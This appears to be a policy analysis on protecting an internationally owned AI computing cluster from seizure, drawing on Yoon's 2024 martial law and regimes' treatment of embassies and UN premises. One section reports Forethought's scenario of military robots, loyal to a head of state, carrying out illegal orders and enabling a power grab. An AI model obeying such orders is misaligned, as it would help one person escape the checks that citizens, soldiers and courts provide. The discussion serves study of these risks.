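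According to Asia Times, more than four in five self-coups attempted by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of traditional coups. A president with an 80% chance of success can gain at most 20 percentage points from the cluster, and has more to lose by angering other governments.

That reasoning assumes the cluster is useful only for winning power. If the cluster also made power easier to keep, for example by replacing officials of doubtful loyalty, seizing it would increase V. A president certain of success would then seize it whenever the increase exceeded qC, which is 27 in this example. The president could also postpone the decision until the struggle was over.

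Harsher penalties for failure make the faction more willing to seize the cluster, because it will give up more for better odds of winning. With L at 100, the faction facing even odds of a foreign response seized the slightly useful cluster because it stood to gain 10 and lose 8.25. If failure meant only removal from office, and L were 20, the gain would fall to 0.05 × 120 = 6 and the faction would stay out. Chin and Wright similarly argue in Portside that the threat of punishment can give leaders who killed dissidents or committed war crimes while in office a reason to fight to stay. Severe penalties may still prevent some coups from starting, but the model covers only what happens after one has begun.

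### Misjudgement, division and gradual seizure

A faction acts on its own estimate of the probabilities, and leaders can be badly wrong. Yoon declared martial law seemingly without the prior support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times, call very unusual. All 190 legislators present, including 18 from his party, voted to end martial law, and it lasted only hours.

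Small errors can change the result. With q at 0.9 and C at 30, seizure looks worthwhile to the faction once it thinks the cluster will raise its chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.58. If the true figure is 0.55, a leader who overrates the cluster by three or four percentage points will send in the troops. Few politicians or generals could estimate the military value of an AI system that closely. Underrating the resolve of foreign governments leads to the same mistake.

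The model also assumes that the faction is neutral towards risk. Ku and Nzelibe argue that people who join coups are unusually willing to take risks. In the most coup-prone African states, 40% of participants in failed coups died, compared with 35% across the continent, yet people kept attempting them. But the frequent coups could instead be the cause of the higher death rate, since governments that face them may execute more of their opponents.

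Members of a faction also have different interests. Suppose V and L are both 100 for a colonel and both 40 for a finance minister. The minister's values are lower because he or she expects a smaller share of power after victory and a comfortable exile after defeat. Both would suffer a breach cost of 30, and q is 0.5. For the slightly useful cluster, the colonel compares 10 with 8.25 and votes to seize it, while the minister compares 4 with 8.25 and votes against. The gap between them is wider if the minister has savings abroad.

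The colonel may be able to ignore this objection, but Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. If seizing the cluster drove the minister and others out of the faction, it could lower the chance of success by more than the computers raised it. Even if the consequences of a breach are too small to frighten the leader, they can still restrain the faction by driving away people the leader needs.

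Gradual seizures of power are harder to deter because they may contain no single moment of breach. Datasets of coups largely leave them out. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, defining them as rapid and illegal, which excludes incremental takeovers by incumbents. Chin and Wright also exclude power grabs that follow legal procedure, such as Evo Morales's escape from term limits in Bolivia in 2017.

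A leader who took over the state in small steps could do the same with the cluster. The government might delay visas for foreign engineers, then require local contractors for maintenance, then require government approval for each large computing job. Suppose that ten such steps each add half a percentage point to the leader's chance of keeping power, starting from 50%, and that each carries only a 5% chance of provoking the full breach cost of 30. The first step brings a gain of 1 for an expected cost of 0.76, and the tenth brings the same gain for 0.83, so the leader benefits from every step. Together, the steps raise the leader's chance of keeping power by five points, as much as sending in soldiers would, at an expected cost of about 8 instead of 14.85. The treaty could list these steps as breaches, which would make a response to each more likely, but foreign governments would still have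 to decide that a late visa justified a confrontation.

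## Whether the people ordered to enter will obey

A faction that decides to seize the cluster needs other people to do it. Officers must pass the order down, soldiers or police must go through the gate, and technicians must keep the machines running afterwards. Any of them can refuse or, with less risk, delay. If the site's legal status led enough of them to refuse or delay, it would protect the cluster even if no foreign government reacted.

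### Coups as guesses about other people

An officer who receives such an order has to guess what other officers will do. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) bases a theory of coups on this guess, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. In his account, officers mainly want to avoid being on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Game theorists call this a coordination game. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects two common views of coups, that they resemble battles and that they resemble violent elections.

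The plotters' main task is then to make their victory look inevitable, often by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, which also notes that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A president who attempts a self-coup outranks every general. The orders come down the usual chain of command, and each officer expects the next one to obey.

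A little arithmetic shows where a treaty could help. Suppose an officer receives an order to enter the cluster and believes that the seizure of power will fail with probability r. If he obeys and it fails, he loses A, mostly years in prison. If he refuses and it succeeds, he loses B, which may be his career or his life. He does better to refuse when

rA > (1 − r)B, or r > B/(A + B).

An officer ordered to enter inviolable premises risks punishment for obeying if the takeover fails and for refusing if it succeeds. If the two punishments are equally severe, he refuses once he thinks failure more likely than success. If the punishment for refusing is three times as severe, he has to be more than 75% sure of failure. But the chance of failure depends on how many other officers refuse, and they are making the same guess about him. General obedience and general refusal can therefore both sustain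 themselves, and it takes a public event to shift the officers from one to the other. Inviolability could supply that event, which would raise the chance of failure, or it could increase the punishment for obeying if the takeover fails.

The political scientist Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to constitutions in 1997. In his model, a ruler can mistreat one group of citizens as long as another group stays quiet, but falls if both resist. The ruler exploits citizens' disagreement about which acts deserve resistance. A constitution helps if it sets a limit in advance and everyone can see when the ruler crosses it. James Fearon made a related argument about elections in 2011. When the date and the rules are public and a ruler cancels the vote, every citizen knows that the others have seen it and may protest too.

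### A treaty line and a constitutional clause

By this reasoning, a treaty boundary helps because officers can immediately recognize a breach. The legality of Yoon's martial law in South Korea, by contrast, depended on whether the country faced a real emergency. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule on his impeachment, according to *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025) by the judge Eungi Hong.

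A signal also works only if its audience cares about it. In Weingast's model, bystanders resist because they could be the next victims, but the direct victims of a seizure at the cluster would be its owners, many of them foreign governments. A captain might see that the order broke a treaty and still doubt that any fellow officer would risk a career over it. Almost everyone cares about an attack on parliament, but its legality is harder to judge. The boundary would probably influence officers most when they learned something about the coup itself from the order to cross it, for instance that a president who claimed to be restoring order had sent the first troops to a building full of other countries' computers.

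### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Yoon's attempt is unusually informative because one of his two main targets was a data site. He sent troops to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by majority vote, and to the National Election Commission. According to The Asia Business Daily's *297 Martial Law Troops Deployed to Election Commission on 12.3*, his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said the troops went to the commission to secure systems so that the authorities could decide whether to investigate alleged fraud in that year's general election.

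The Commission is an independent constitutional body, and its secretary general believed that martial law did not apply to it. Its independence did not keep the troops out or even delay them. Opposition lawmakers who studied the security footage found that ten soldiers with pistols entered the Commission's headquarters and that six of them went straight to the computer room (The Asia Business Daily, *Opposition Lawmakers on National Assembly's Public Administration Committee Analyze CCTV*).

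| Time | Event | After the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | 0 |
| 10:31 p.m. | Soldiers enter the Commission's computer room | 4 minutes |
| 10:43 to 10:45 p.m. | They photograph servers, including the one for the voter list | 16 to 18 minutes |
| about 1:00 a.m. | The Assembly votes to end martial law | about 2½ hours |
| about 1:50 a.m. | Troops leave the Commission's headquarters | about 3½ hours |
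| about 4:30 a.m. | The government lifts martial law | about 6 hours |

(The Korea Herald timeline that Inquirer republished as *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) puts the declaration four minutes earlier, at 10:23.)

In all, 297 troops went to three of the Commission's sites. Those at the headquarters took the phones of five night-duty staff, controlled the entrances and stayed for about 3 hours and 20 minutes, according to a Commission statement (The Asia Business Daily, *The Election Commission*). The police, who had prepared 333 live rounds, guarded the outside of the Commission's premises while the soldiers worked inside (The Asia Business Daily, *Police Prepared '333 Live Bullets and 11 Blank Cartridges'*).

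The soldiers who entered the building belonged to the Defense Intelligence Command. The Defense Counterintelligence Command had orders for the same building, but its troops never went in. Colonel Yoo Jae-won, the unit's head of cybersecurity, later testified that his orders were to secure the computer room or, failing that, to remove the hard disks. Another colonel, Lee Jong-hun, doubted that the order was legal but feared punishment for insubordination, "so we only moved" (The Asia Business Daily, *Yoon: "Martial Law Is Like a Quasi-Military Government"*). According to an opposition lawmaker's press release, some of the unit's men ate instant noodles at a convenience store near the Commission, and one officer turned back at a motorway rest stop (The Korea Times, *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways*, 2024). The officers' sworn testimony also describes troops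 who set out but did not go in.

Open refusal was rarer. According to The Asia Business Daily, the military's Investigation Headquarters said it turned down four requests for 100 investigators because it saw no legal basis for them.

Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told the special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The Capital Defense Command sent about 200 troops, but only about 40 reached the grounds and none entered the main building. When their commander, Lee Jin-woo, asked his subordinates whether they could drag lawmakers out, they replied that even getting in was hard, and he did not repeat the order (The Korea Times, 2024). The police were more obedient. Yoon phoned their chief six times, and officers sealed the compound so thoroughly that some lawmakers had to climb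 the wall to vote.

The troops withdrew after the vote, and the Commission reported that they had removed none of its internal materials. When the Constitutional Court dismissed Yoon in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police", in The Korea Herald's translation of *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The court also found that the warrantless search of the Commission, one of the five acts on which it judged him, had infringed the Commission's independence.

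### What made them stall

The officers who testified doubted from the beginning that their orders were legal. They set out anyway because the penalty for refusing was immediate and certain, while the penalty for obeying was distant and uncertain. They formally obeyed but delayed carrying out the orders, which kept them safe whichever side won. This evidence does not establish that the law itself held the soldiers back.

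The clearest legal objection also came late. Jeong Seong-woo, a division head in the Counterintelligence Command, told the Assembly that he had asked military lawyers whether his men could lawfully copy the Commission's server or take it away. Seven legal officers strongly opposed both. The Asia Business Daily reported that the consultation took place between about 1 and 2 a.m. By then the Assembly was voting or had voted, and Yoon was visibly losing. Singh would expect lawyers and soldiers to become more willing to object at about that point. Jeong said he worried that a court might reject the data as illegally obtained evidence, a concern that would have applied to a server in almost any office. Nothing in his testimony suggests that the Commission's special status was decisive.

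The contrast between the two commands suggests that obedience depended more on which unit received the order than on which building it was told to enter. A commentary in BizHankook, *Why did the Counterintelligence Command and the Intelligence Command take such different paths*, attributes the difference to their histories. The government had dissolved and reorganized the counterintelligence service after a scandal over martial law plans in 2018, and its officers had learned that no politician would protect them if they took sides. The Intelligence Command had no such experience, and its chief had recently tightened his control over it. This explanation is plausible, but the intelligence troops were also in position before most officers knew that anything was happening, so they had less reason to hesitate.

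The four minutes are the most discouraging figure for a protected AI cluster, because no signal can coordinate resistance to an entry that is over before the news is out. Refusal mattered later, when soldiers already held the building and would have had to unplug servers or copy data. Treaty status would therefore have to influence people during an occupation as well as at the moment of entry.

### Who could go to prison for entering

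South Korean courts have since made it much clearer that officers who obey risk long prison terms. In September 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five commanders to between 9 and 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). A month earlier, it had given 12 and 10 years to two officers who led troops at the Assembly (Segye Ilbo, report on the sentencing of Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, 2026). In early December, Yoon's appeal against his life sentence was pending. Prosecutors were seeking the death penalty, and the High Court was due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

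Yeo In-hyung, whose counterintelligence troops stayed outside the Commission, received a longer sentence than Moon Sang-ho, whose intelligence troops went in. Yeo received 18 years because he had helped to plan the operation and had tried to have politicians arrested. Moon received 12 years. The court reasoned that his command had no power to investigate anyone in peacetime, so he must have known that detaining the Commission's staff and taking its data were illegal, as Choi Ki-chul (2026) reported for iNews24.

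These penalties all arise under domestic law and fall on people whose side lost, but international law could in principle reach an officer whose side won. The main instrument, the 1973 Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes against Internationally Protected Persons, requires its parties to make certain attacks a crime. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. An officer who took part in such an attack could therefore be arrested while travelling abroad years later, even if his regime still governed at home.

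The convention primarily protects people, including officials and agents of intergovernmental organizations who are entitled to special protection under international law at the time and place of the attack. Soldiers who killed or kidnapped such an official would commit a crime under the convention. A contractor who serviced the cooling system might have no protected status at all, and an engineer whose only immunity was from lawsuits over official work might have to argue that this counted as special protection. The owners could settle this by listing the staff and contractors entitled to special protection in the headquarters agreement.

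The 1973 convention protects buildings much less than people. It makes a violent attack on official premises a crime only if the attack is likely to endanger a protected person's safety or liberty. Soldiers who walked into an unstaffed server hall and carried out the chips would breach the site's inviolability but commit no crime under the convention. An AI cluster may need very few people on site, and the more automated it is, the less the convention protects it. The owners could make up for this by keeping protected staff in the building or by making unlawful entry a separate crime in their own treaty.

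Returning to the officer's choice, let D be the loss he expects from prosecution abroad if he obeys and the seizure succeeds. He now refuses when

r > (B − D)/(A + B − D).

With A and B at 10 and D at 2, the threshold falls from 50% to about 44%. This helps only slightly, and D may be smaller than 2 because sitting heads of state are immune from arrest abroad, former officials may claim immunity for official acts, and an officer can avoid travelling.

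An accused soldier would also say that he was following orders. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows this defence only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute covers war crimes and similar offences, so it would not normally apply to the seizure of a data centre, but many national military codes have a comparable rule. American military law, for instance, denies the defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

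An order to secure a computing site during an emergency is not manifestly illegal in the way an order to shoot unarmed villagers is, because soldiers routinely guard infrastructure in emergencies. The defence of obeying orders would probably fail for a commander who had seen legal advice, and for troops who beat or abducted staff, because the illegality would be manifest in those cases. A private who had only stood in a corridor would have a good chance of acquittal, and because he would expect that beforehand, the law would give him little reason to refuse.

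### Ignorance, paperwork and picked troops

Much of this assumes that the soldiers know the building is protected by treaty, but a conscript may never have heard of the treaty. The owners can inform soldiers at little expense by posting a notice at the gate in the host's language, regularly briefing nearby units, and playing a recorded warning that states the penalty for entry. These measures would also make it harder for soldiers to plead ignorance later. On Singh's theory, their main value is that each soldier would know that the others had read the same notice.

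Legal authorisation is harder to counter. South Korean law gives a martial law commander powers of search, seizure and arrest, and authority over all administrative and judicial matters (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*). The police at the Assembly imposed their second, stricter blockade after reading the martial law decree. At his trial, Yoon argued that martial law allowed troops to enter and check the state of a database. Yeo's defence was that he had carried out an explicit order from the commander-in-chief.

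The documents behind Yoon's declaration of martial law were defective. In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his conviction for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and for falsifying the official proclamation to hide that he had done so (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). No soldier could have checked the cabinet's minutes that night. A faction could just as easily forge the owners' consent to enter a cluster. With a code or a phone line for confirming consent with an official abroad, any officer could discover the forgery, if the faction had not cut the line and the officer was willing to check.

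A leader can also choose who receives the order. Prosecutors allege that the Counterintelligence Command screened generals between March and September 2024 to exclude opponents of martial law and keep the key commanders in place (Financial News, 2026). Police also obtained testimony about a separate investigation unit under Noh Sang-won, a former intelligence commander, whose first task was to secure the Commission's servers (The Asia Business Daily, *Police Secure Testimony That 'Prosecutors Also Come to the National Election Commission'*). Controlling a parliament may take hundreds of soldiers, but controlling a data centre at night may take only a few dozen, and almost any leader can find that many loyal men. Legal status would have more effect on the larger number of people the faction needs later, including the relief unit, the engineers, and the commander who must decide whether to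 recapture the site.

South Korea's defence ministry proposed protecting soldiers who refuse clearly illegal orders. Opposition lawmakers worried that this would disrupt the chain of command, and a later draft included a right to object when an order's legality is disputed (Asia News Network, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). A right to refuse would lower B, the term that seems to have mattered most to the Korean officers. A host state could adopt such a right for the cluster alone, with much less risk to discipline.

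### Forces that cannot refuse

Every restraint described so far depends on a person who hesitates to obey. Forethought argues that advanced AI could replace that person. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, but a leader could replace them with AI systems "singularly loyal" to one individual. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because AI would do the strikers' work.

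One of Forethought's scenarios describes how this could happen without a plot. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. If such a force were sent to a protected cluster, it would not stall on the way. It would not fear prison or need to guess what other units were doing, so neither A nor r would affect its behavior.

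Military robots could also make the boundary firmer. A manufacturer could program every robot not to enter the site's coordinates without the owners' code, whereas a conscript may not know that the site is inviolable. Forethought recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law, buying military systems from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup, but says a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. A software restriction protects the cluster only while someone outside the faction controls the updates.

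Much depends on whether the army is automated before a faction tries to seize the cluster. If the faction needs the cluster's computing power to build a loyal machine force, it has to rely on people to take the cluster, and they can still stall. If obedient machines have already replaced the soldiers, the faction can enter without anyone's cooperation. The owners therefore have an interest in how far the host automates its army and police, which headquarters agreements have never covered and few governments would willingly discuss with them.

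## What regimes born of coups and revolutions did with protected premises

Yoon's self-coup failed within hours, and the election commission his troops entered was a South Korean body that no treaty protected. Nine regimes in eight countries, from Peru in 1949 to Yemen in 2026, provide a closer test of inviolability. They took or kept power by force or against the constitution, lasted longer than Yoon's attempt, and had to decide whether to respect embassies or international offices on their territory. Some left a wanted man inside an embassy for years, while the Taliban broke into a United Nations compound on their first night in Kabul.

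### Refugees behind embassy gates

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. Thousands of his supporters fled into embassies in Santiago, along with left-wing exiles from other Latin American countries. The junta regarded these people as enemies but let nearly all of them go abroad. By mid-July 1974 it had granted safe-conducts, which guarantee free passage out of a country, to 2,945 Chileans and 1,124 foreigners sheltering in diplomatic missions, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1974).

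The junta believed it had serious charges against 133 of the Chileans it let out. Soldiers could easily have entered the diplomatic premises and seized them, but the junta gave them passes to leave and then asked the countries that had taken them in to extradite them. All six replies it had received by August 1974 were refusals.

The United Nations refugee agency also helped to set up six refugee houses, which had weaker legal protection than embassies because their status came from the junta's own Decree 1308 of October 1973. The decree let the government demand the surrender of anyone against whom it had specific charges. The government did so in only three cases, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights judged the houses almost as inviolable as embassies. If protection that the junta could have cancelled at any time held nearly as well as protection under the Vienna Convention,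 the junta probably had its own reasons for letting people leave.

The last embassy case shows one of those reasons. By August 1974 the only people still sheltering in any mission were nine Chileans in the Italian embassy. Italy had not regularized its diplomatic representation since the coup, and the junta refused to let the nine leave until it did. The junta said it would then release them, despite having specific charges against them. It was using the nine to win Italy's acceptance, and a raid would have ruined its chance of a deal.

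United Nations employees had much less protection outside UN premises. In *Intervención de Alicia Bárcena, Secretaria Ejecutiva de la CEPAL*, a speech she gave as head of the UN's economic commission for the region, Bárcena (2016) recalled what happened to two of its staff. On the afternoon of 5 October 1973, a patrol of marines came to the commission's gates in Santiago for Fernando Olivares Mori, a young employee of its demographic centre. They detained him, and he disappeared. Carmelo Soria left the building on 14 July 1976, and agents of the DINA, the junta's secret police, tortured and murdered him, then made his death look like a car accident. They may have struck after he left because they could not have disguised a raid on the building that way.

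The people in Santiago's embassies were mostly of minor importance to the junta, but an earlier military regime in Peru had faced a harder case. General Manuel Odría took power in October 1948, and the following January Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of the country's largest opposition party, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. The International Court of Justice held in 1950 that Colombia had not granted asylum in accordance with the regional convention, but in 1951 it held that Colombia had no duty to hand him over. Odría's troops surrounded the embassy but never went in. Haya de la Torre left for exile in April 1954, after more than five years inside.

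### Blockade instead of entry

A regime can put pressure on an embassy without entering it by cutting off its electricity, water, visitors and food. Honduras tried this in 2009. Soldiers arrested President Manuel Zelaya on 28 June and flew him to Costa Rica, and Roberto Micheletti replaced him. On 21 September Zelaya slipped back into the country and appeared in the Brazilian embassy in Tegucigalpa. The Washington Times (2009) reported that he faced charges including treason. Hundreds of soldiers and riot police surrounded the building.

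US Embassy Tegucigalpa's *Zelaya's New Control Center* (2009), a confidential cable, relayed a phone call in which the Brazilian chargé d'affaires told the American ambassador that Zelaya and his followers held most of the Brazilian embassy compound. They were running a well-organized political operation from it, in constant contact with supporters around the country. Zelaya continued even though Brazil's foreign minister had asked him not to. His guards had arrived with guns, which embassy staff persuaded them to lock in a vault. Micheletti's government could plausibly complain that Brazil was letting its embassy serve as a campaign office, but under the Vienna Convention even such abuse doesn't give the host a right to enter.

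The regime cut the embassy's utilities on the day Zelaya appeared. American diplomats then negotiated with the security forces, and by the morning of 23 September the electricity and water were back. More than 150 of Zelaya's supporters and seven embassy employees had left without arrest, and the regime had delivered food and drinking water for the roughly 100 people who remained. The regime kept harassing the embassy in other ways. Brazil's foreign minister told the Security Council that the embassy was "virtually under siege", with its food and vehicles restricted and loudspeakers set up outside, according to UN News' *Security of Brazilian Embassy in Honduras must be ensured*. The Council's members condemned the intimidation and called on the regime to restore all services.

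On 27 September Micheletti declared a state of siege and gave Brazil an ultimatum to define Zelaya's status. His foreign minister told reporters that the army had stayed out of the embassy "out of courtesy", which a commentary published by Brookings described as a hint that a raid was days away. No raid took place, and in October the regime instead filed a case against Brazil at the International Court of Justice, which the next government dropped. Zelaya stayed in the embassy until 27 January 2010, when an elected successor took office, and then left for the Dominican Republic under a safe-conduct.

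The junta in Niger used a blockade for longer and with more success. After soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, they wanted France, the former colonial power, out. In late August they gave the French ambassador, Sylvain Itté, 48 hours to leave. France replied that the coup's leaders were not the legitimate government and kept him in his post. The junta then declared that he no longer had diplomatic immunity and ordered the police to expel him (Mednick, 2023, *Niger's military regime orders police to expel French ambassador*, Associated Press).

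The legal position was awkward for both France and the junta. The Vienna Convention lets a host state declare any diplomat unwelcome without giving reasons, and stop treating him as a diplomat if his government does not withdraw him. France denied that the junta could use this right on Niger's behalf, yet expected it to perform Niger's duties under the same convention. In the Tinoco case, Taft judged a government by its control rather than its legitimacy. That test would probably have favoured the junta on the expulsion, but it would not have excused what the junta did to the building, because an embassy remains protected even when the ambassador loses his own protection.

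The police did not break in to remove Itté, who left in late September after President Macron gave way, but the pressure on the embassy continued. JURIST's *France closes embassy in Niger amid rising tensions after coup* quotes the French foreign ministry as saying that Niger blockaded the embassy for five months, restricted its employees' movements and turned away every diplomat sent to join it. France called this a clear violation of the convention and closed the embassy in January 2024, so the junta achieved its aim without entering the premises.

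A blockade has several advantages over a raid for a regime. The regime can describe the soldiers who stop deliveries at the gate as guards, which the host has a duty to post. It can also tighten the blockade gradually and lift it when a foreign government objects, as Micheletti did within two days, whereas it cannot undo a raid. Outsiders therefore have less reason to respond to a blockade with sanctions. In the earlier model, a blockade lowers both q, the chance that they respond, and C, the cost if they do.

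A blockade can stop the occupants from using the premises, but it does not give the regime what is inside. In Tegucigalpa it did not fully stop the occupants either, since Zelaya kept in touch with his supporters while the regime jammed his communications. A faction that only wanted to keep others from using a protected site could settle for a blockade, but one that needed the contents would have to persuade the occupants to surrender them or enter and take them.

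### Rulers who went in

Iran's revolutionaries invaded the American embassy twice in 1979. On 14 February, days after the revolution, an armed group overran it, and the provisional government removed the attackers within hours. On 4 November militant students broke in, and this time the authorities made no serious effort to stop them. The students took more than 60 Americans hostage and demanded the return of the deposed shah, who was in the United States for medical treatment. They also seized the embassy's files, including shredded documents that they pieced together by hand and later published in dozens of volumes.

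Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, approved the seizure. On 17 November he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the shah and his property. Mehdi Bazargan, the moderate prime minister, had already resigned two days after the students broke in, and power had passed to the clerics. The clerics lost support abroad by breaching the embassy's inviolability, but the breach helped them defeat their domestic rivals.

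The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages on 15 December 1979 and gave its judgment on 24 May 1980, about 200 days into the captivity. It found that the students had not been acting for the state when they broke in, but that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. Khomeini's approval then turned the continuing occupation into an act of the state. The judges found by 13 votes to 2 that Iran had violated its obligations, and unanimously ordered it to free the hostages and give up the premises. Iran did not appear in court or comply. It held the hostages for another eight months after the judgment, until a settlement that also dealt with the Iranian assets the United States had frozen.

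The same authorities did protect the Soviet embassy when a crowd attacked it on 1 January 1980, and the court cited this as evidence that they could protect embassies when they chose to.

Mohammad Najibullah, Afghanistan's last communist president, agreed to resign in April 1992 as the mujahideen, the Islamist groups fighting his government, closed in on Kabul. A UN envoy tried to smuggle him out of the country, but men at the airport recognized him and turned him back, and he took refuge in a UN compound. The mujahideen had good reason to want him, since he had run the secret police before becoming president. *The day time ran out for Najibullah borrowed time runs out* (McGirk, 1996) reports that after the mujahideen took power, the government of Burhanuddin Rabbani left him in the compound because he was officially under UN protection.

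The arrangement ended after four and a half years, when the Taliban entered Kabul. At about 3 a.m. on 27 September 1996, Najibullah realized that the guards outside had deserted. He radioed another UN building for help and got no answer. Taliban fighters then broke in, beat him, shot him and hung his body from a traffic post near the palace. They later returned for his brother and killed him too. In *When the Taliban came, Kabul fell silent and women covered their heads*, Horner (1996) describes hearing the start of these events over a UN radio in a cellar in the city. A voice reported that five people had come to the compound and wanted to see "our special guest", and another asked who they were.

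The government's forces had abandoned Kabul a few hours earlier, so Rabbani's restraint no longer protected the compound. During those hours, no host was able to protect it, and no new regime had yet considered what it owed the United Nations. Five men were enough to end the protection, and probably none of them considered the 1946 convention.

The Houthis have breached protected premises in Yemen for years. The armed movement seized the capital, Sana'a, in late 2014 and has governed much of the north since then. Most embassies left in early 2015, and in November 2021 the Houthis broke into the compound of the closed American embassy and detained local employees. UN agencies stayed to deliver aid, and some detentions of their staff date back to 2021. In June 2024 the Houthis seized 13 UN employees in one wave of raids, and in the following weeks they forced their way into the UN human rights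 office in Sana'a. The Secretary-General condemned the forced entry in the United Nations' *Deeply Concerned about UN Personnel Detained in Yemen by Houthis*. The Houthis returned the office, according to WAM, the Emirati news agency, but did not release the detained employees.

On 31 August 2025 the Houthis detained at least 11 more UN staff, entered the World Food Programme's premises by force and took UN property, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. The Houthis have accused UN staff of spying for the United States and Israel, which the UN denies. On 18 October armed men entered the main UN compound in Sana'a. International staff fared better than Yemeni staff. Two days after the raid, the 15 international staff there could again move around the compound, and the Houthis had released five Yemeni colleagues detained in the raid, but about 53 other locally recruited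 employees were still held at unknown places, according to UN News' *Yemen* (2025).

The United Nations in Yemen also protested that the Houthis had taken, without permission or explanation, equipment it needed to operate in the country at all. They had also kept UN humanitarian flights out of Sana'a for more than a month, although these were the only way for staff of international charities to enter or leave Houthi territory.

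On 10 September 2026 Houthi forces captured the Red Sea port of Mokha after hours of fighting (Xinhua, *Yemen's Houthis seize control of Red Sea city of Mocha*, 2026). They also took over a compound there that several UN agencies shared, along with its assets, including some fuel. All the staff had left before they arrived, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026). At the end of October the UN announced that Mohammad al-Shami, an employee of its human rights office held by the Houthis since June 2024, had died in custody. His family had only recently learned of his death, more than a month after it happened (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Demands Probe into Death of Its Employee in Houthi Custody*, 2026). He was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026).

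The United Nations has protested each time, but the number of detainees has grown. The Houthis were holding around 70 UN personnel on 25 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026). They have evidently concluded that further breaches will bring them few consequences.

### A central bank with money inside

The closest parallel to a protected AI cluster is the Central Bank of West African States (BCEAO), which issues a common currency for eight countries from its headquarters in Dakar, Senegal. It also holds their governments' accounts, and its branches in the member states are inviolable. In January 2011 the ruler of Côte d'Ivoire needed the contents of one of these branches.

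President Laurent Gbagbo lost Côte d'Ivoire's November 2010 election, according to the electoral commission and the United Nations. The constitutional council then threw out more than half a million votes from the strongholds of his opponent, Alassane Ouattara, and declared Gbagbo the winner. Gbagbo kept the army, while other governments recognized Ouattara. On 23 December the regional central bank (BCEAO) also recognized Ouattara and denied Gbagbo access to the state's funds, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d'Ivoire*. But the bank's governor was an ally of Gbagbo, who kept withdrawing money. Ouattara's acting finance minister put the total at 57 billion francs, about $120 million, in Fox News' *Gbagbo seizes Ivory Coast electricity company*.

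On 22 January 2011 the leaders of the union the bank belongs to met in Bamako and accepted the governor's resignation. In a communiqué reprinted by BCEAO (2018), they also reaffirmed that the union's premises were inviolable and asked the "legitimate" Ivorian authorities to keep them safe. That meant Ouattara, but he did not control the police, and the authorities who could protect the bank were the ones threatening it.

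Three days later Gbagbo's finance minister announced on state television that the government was taking over the bank's offices in the country and that their employees would answer to local officials. The government wanted to keep control of the money that paid civil servants and soldiers, according to the Associated Press' *Ivory Coast leader orders seizure of regional bank* (2011). Soldiers and military police surrounded the bank's main office in Abidjan the next day. The bank ordered its Ivorian branches to close, and its head office in Dakar shut down the electronic system that handled international transfers.

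Gbagbo now had the building but not the network that made it useful. Commercial banks had to clear every cheque by hand, and the BCEAO threatened to prosecute any that worked with the seized branches. Fox News' *Banks close amid political crisis in Ivory Coast* reports that BNP Paribas's local subsidiary suspended business and Citibank closed its offices. A banker told the Mail & Guardian that everything might freeze within ten days.

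It is less clear how much cash Gbagbo found. Local newspapers reported that his men had emptied the safes, while Ouattara's minister, who had reason to play down the loss, said there was little money inside. Gbagbo stayed in power for more than two months after the takeover. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why moves to cut off Gbagbo's funds couldn't prevent war* described soldiers eventually raiding banks and the stock exchange to find their pay. Ouattara's forces, with French and UN support, captured Gbagbo in April 2011. Cutting off the network made the seizure much less useful but did not prevent or reverse it.

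On 1 February the union's ministers condemned the occupation of the branches as a flagrant breach of Côte d'Ivoire's treaty commitments. Gbagbo's government did not withdraw, and it extended the occupation. On 21 February the Commission Bancaire de l'UMOA (2011), the union's banking regulator, reported that its Abidjan seat was occupied and that its equipment and documents had been seized. It pointed out that its founding rules made the seat inviolable and barred any confiscation.

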